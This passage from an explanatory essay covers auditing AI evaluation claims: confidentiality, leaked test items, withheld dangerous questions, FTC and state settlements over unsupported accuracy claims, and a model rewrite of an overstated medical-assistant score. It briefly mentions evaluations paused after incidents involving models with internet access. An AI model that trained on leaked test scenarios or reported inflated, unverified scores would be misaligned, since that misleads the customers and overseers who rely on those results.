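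Companies also worry about trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which a separate "clean team" examines confidential information but takes no part in decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could similarly work on the company's premises or laptops, then publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board. An outsider can also test a model using technology that protects both the model and the test questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

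This objection is weak when the hospital asks only for transcripts. They show what the product said to simulated patients, which any customer could find out by using it. The transcripts contain no real patients' data, so the vendor can't refuse on privacy grounds.

The risk of leaking test items is more serious. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single sample question to show readers what the test is like while keeping the other questions private. But even a private test can leak while someone is running it, which is why ARC Prize refused to run its hidden test on Claude Fable 5. The hospital should get a written promise that the vendor won't keep or train on its new scenarios, and it should write different ones for the next test in case the vendor breaks that promise.

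Some details, such as questions about making a biological weapon, are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving these details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and including its statement in the public report. This is a good solution if the statement describes what the reviewer examined, because "an outside expert reviewed our methods" could mean anything from a phone call to a month of work.

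Running a test can be dangerous too. Ryan reports that after incidents involving its own systems, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. An outsider who repeats such a test needs an environment at least as secure as the company's. Re-grading old transcripts avoids this risk because nobody has to run the model again.

Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could turn into a box-ticking exercise. They want an official body to supervise auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. TPC has a modest version of this. It examines auditors on each of its tests and can revoke their certification. Supervision would help, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest when the vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

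### When a score is an advertisement

In the United States, a vendor's score can also be an advertising claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, requires companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement says that tests prove something, the company must have tests that prove it.

In December 2024, the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software. IntelliVision had claimed that its software had no gender or racial bias and that it had trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for the claim about bias, and that it had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people, plus altered copies of those images. The settlement prohibited IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent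 and reliable testing.

Workado advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, and that the tool's model had been developed for academic writing. A settlement required Workado to stop making unsupported accuracy claims, keep the evidence for any future claims and notify customers.

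In the case closest to the invented one, Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged in 2024 that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. Under the settlement, it had to either explain how it defined and calculated any such rate or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. It also had to warn customers about known risks. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent summaries without a severe hallucination.

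All three companies settled, so the cases don't show how much evidence a court would require, but they suggest that a vendor should be able to produce its test records before it publishes a number.

NPR reports that the six companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The steps are voluntary, and evaluators still have no uniform set of rules. As NPR describes it, the pledge requires less than these settlements in one respect, because a company could keep it without letting anyone check the scores in its launch posts.

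### The invented claim, rewritten

To rewrite the launch post, the vendor has to answer some questions that the hospital has left open. Suppose it ran one campaign on version 2.1 of the product, with the normal safeguards on, and chose the scenarios to leave out before it started. It used the public scenarios during development, and it never compared its grader with clinicians. An honest statement could then read:

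> Version 2.1 of our assistant, with its normal safeguards on, passed 352 of 400 trials (88%) in an internal evaluation derived from the published methodology. Nobody outside the company has verified this result, and it is not comparable with results from the full methodology. We ran 40 of the 60 scenarios. Before the test, we left out 20 that we considered not applicable, and we have published the list with our reasons. The pass rate on all 60 could be anywhere from 59% to 92%. We ran each scenario ten times instead of the prescribed five. The product passed every run of 32 scenarios and four of the ten runs of each of the other eight. For new scenarios of the same kind, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is about 80% to 96%, but the product may do worse on them because we used the published scenarios during development. Our own AI model graded all the trials without the human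 checking that the methodology requires, and we do not know how many failures it misses. It found no critical failures. Even if it missed none, the product could still fail critically in up to 7.2% of uses like those we tested (95% upper bound, based on 40 scenarios). We have no evidence about critical failures in the 20 scenarios we left out. We previously announced a score of 97, on a scale where 0 is the 60% pass rate of a basic chatbot and 100 is the 89% pass rate of the best earlier product. The published methodology does not use this scale. This was our only campaign with this version. We have published the settings, the grader's instructions, the rubric and the result of every trial, and customers may read the transcripts.

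This is too long for a launch post, but the vendor could link to it from a shorter claim: "In unverified testing, our assistant passed 88% of trials on 40 of the methodology's 60 scenarios. Our own AI model graded the trials and found no critical failures." The shorter claim leaves out a lot, but it no longer suggests a nearly perfect product.

The vendor could also remove most of the qualifications by finishing the test. If the 20 missing scenarios are applicable, it could run each five times on the same version for about $2,000. It could then add the first five runs of each of the other 40 scenarios, which it already has. That would make the 300 trials the methodology prescribes, and clinicians could check them all in about 25 hours.
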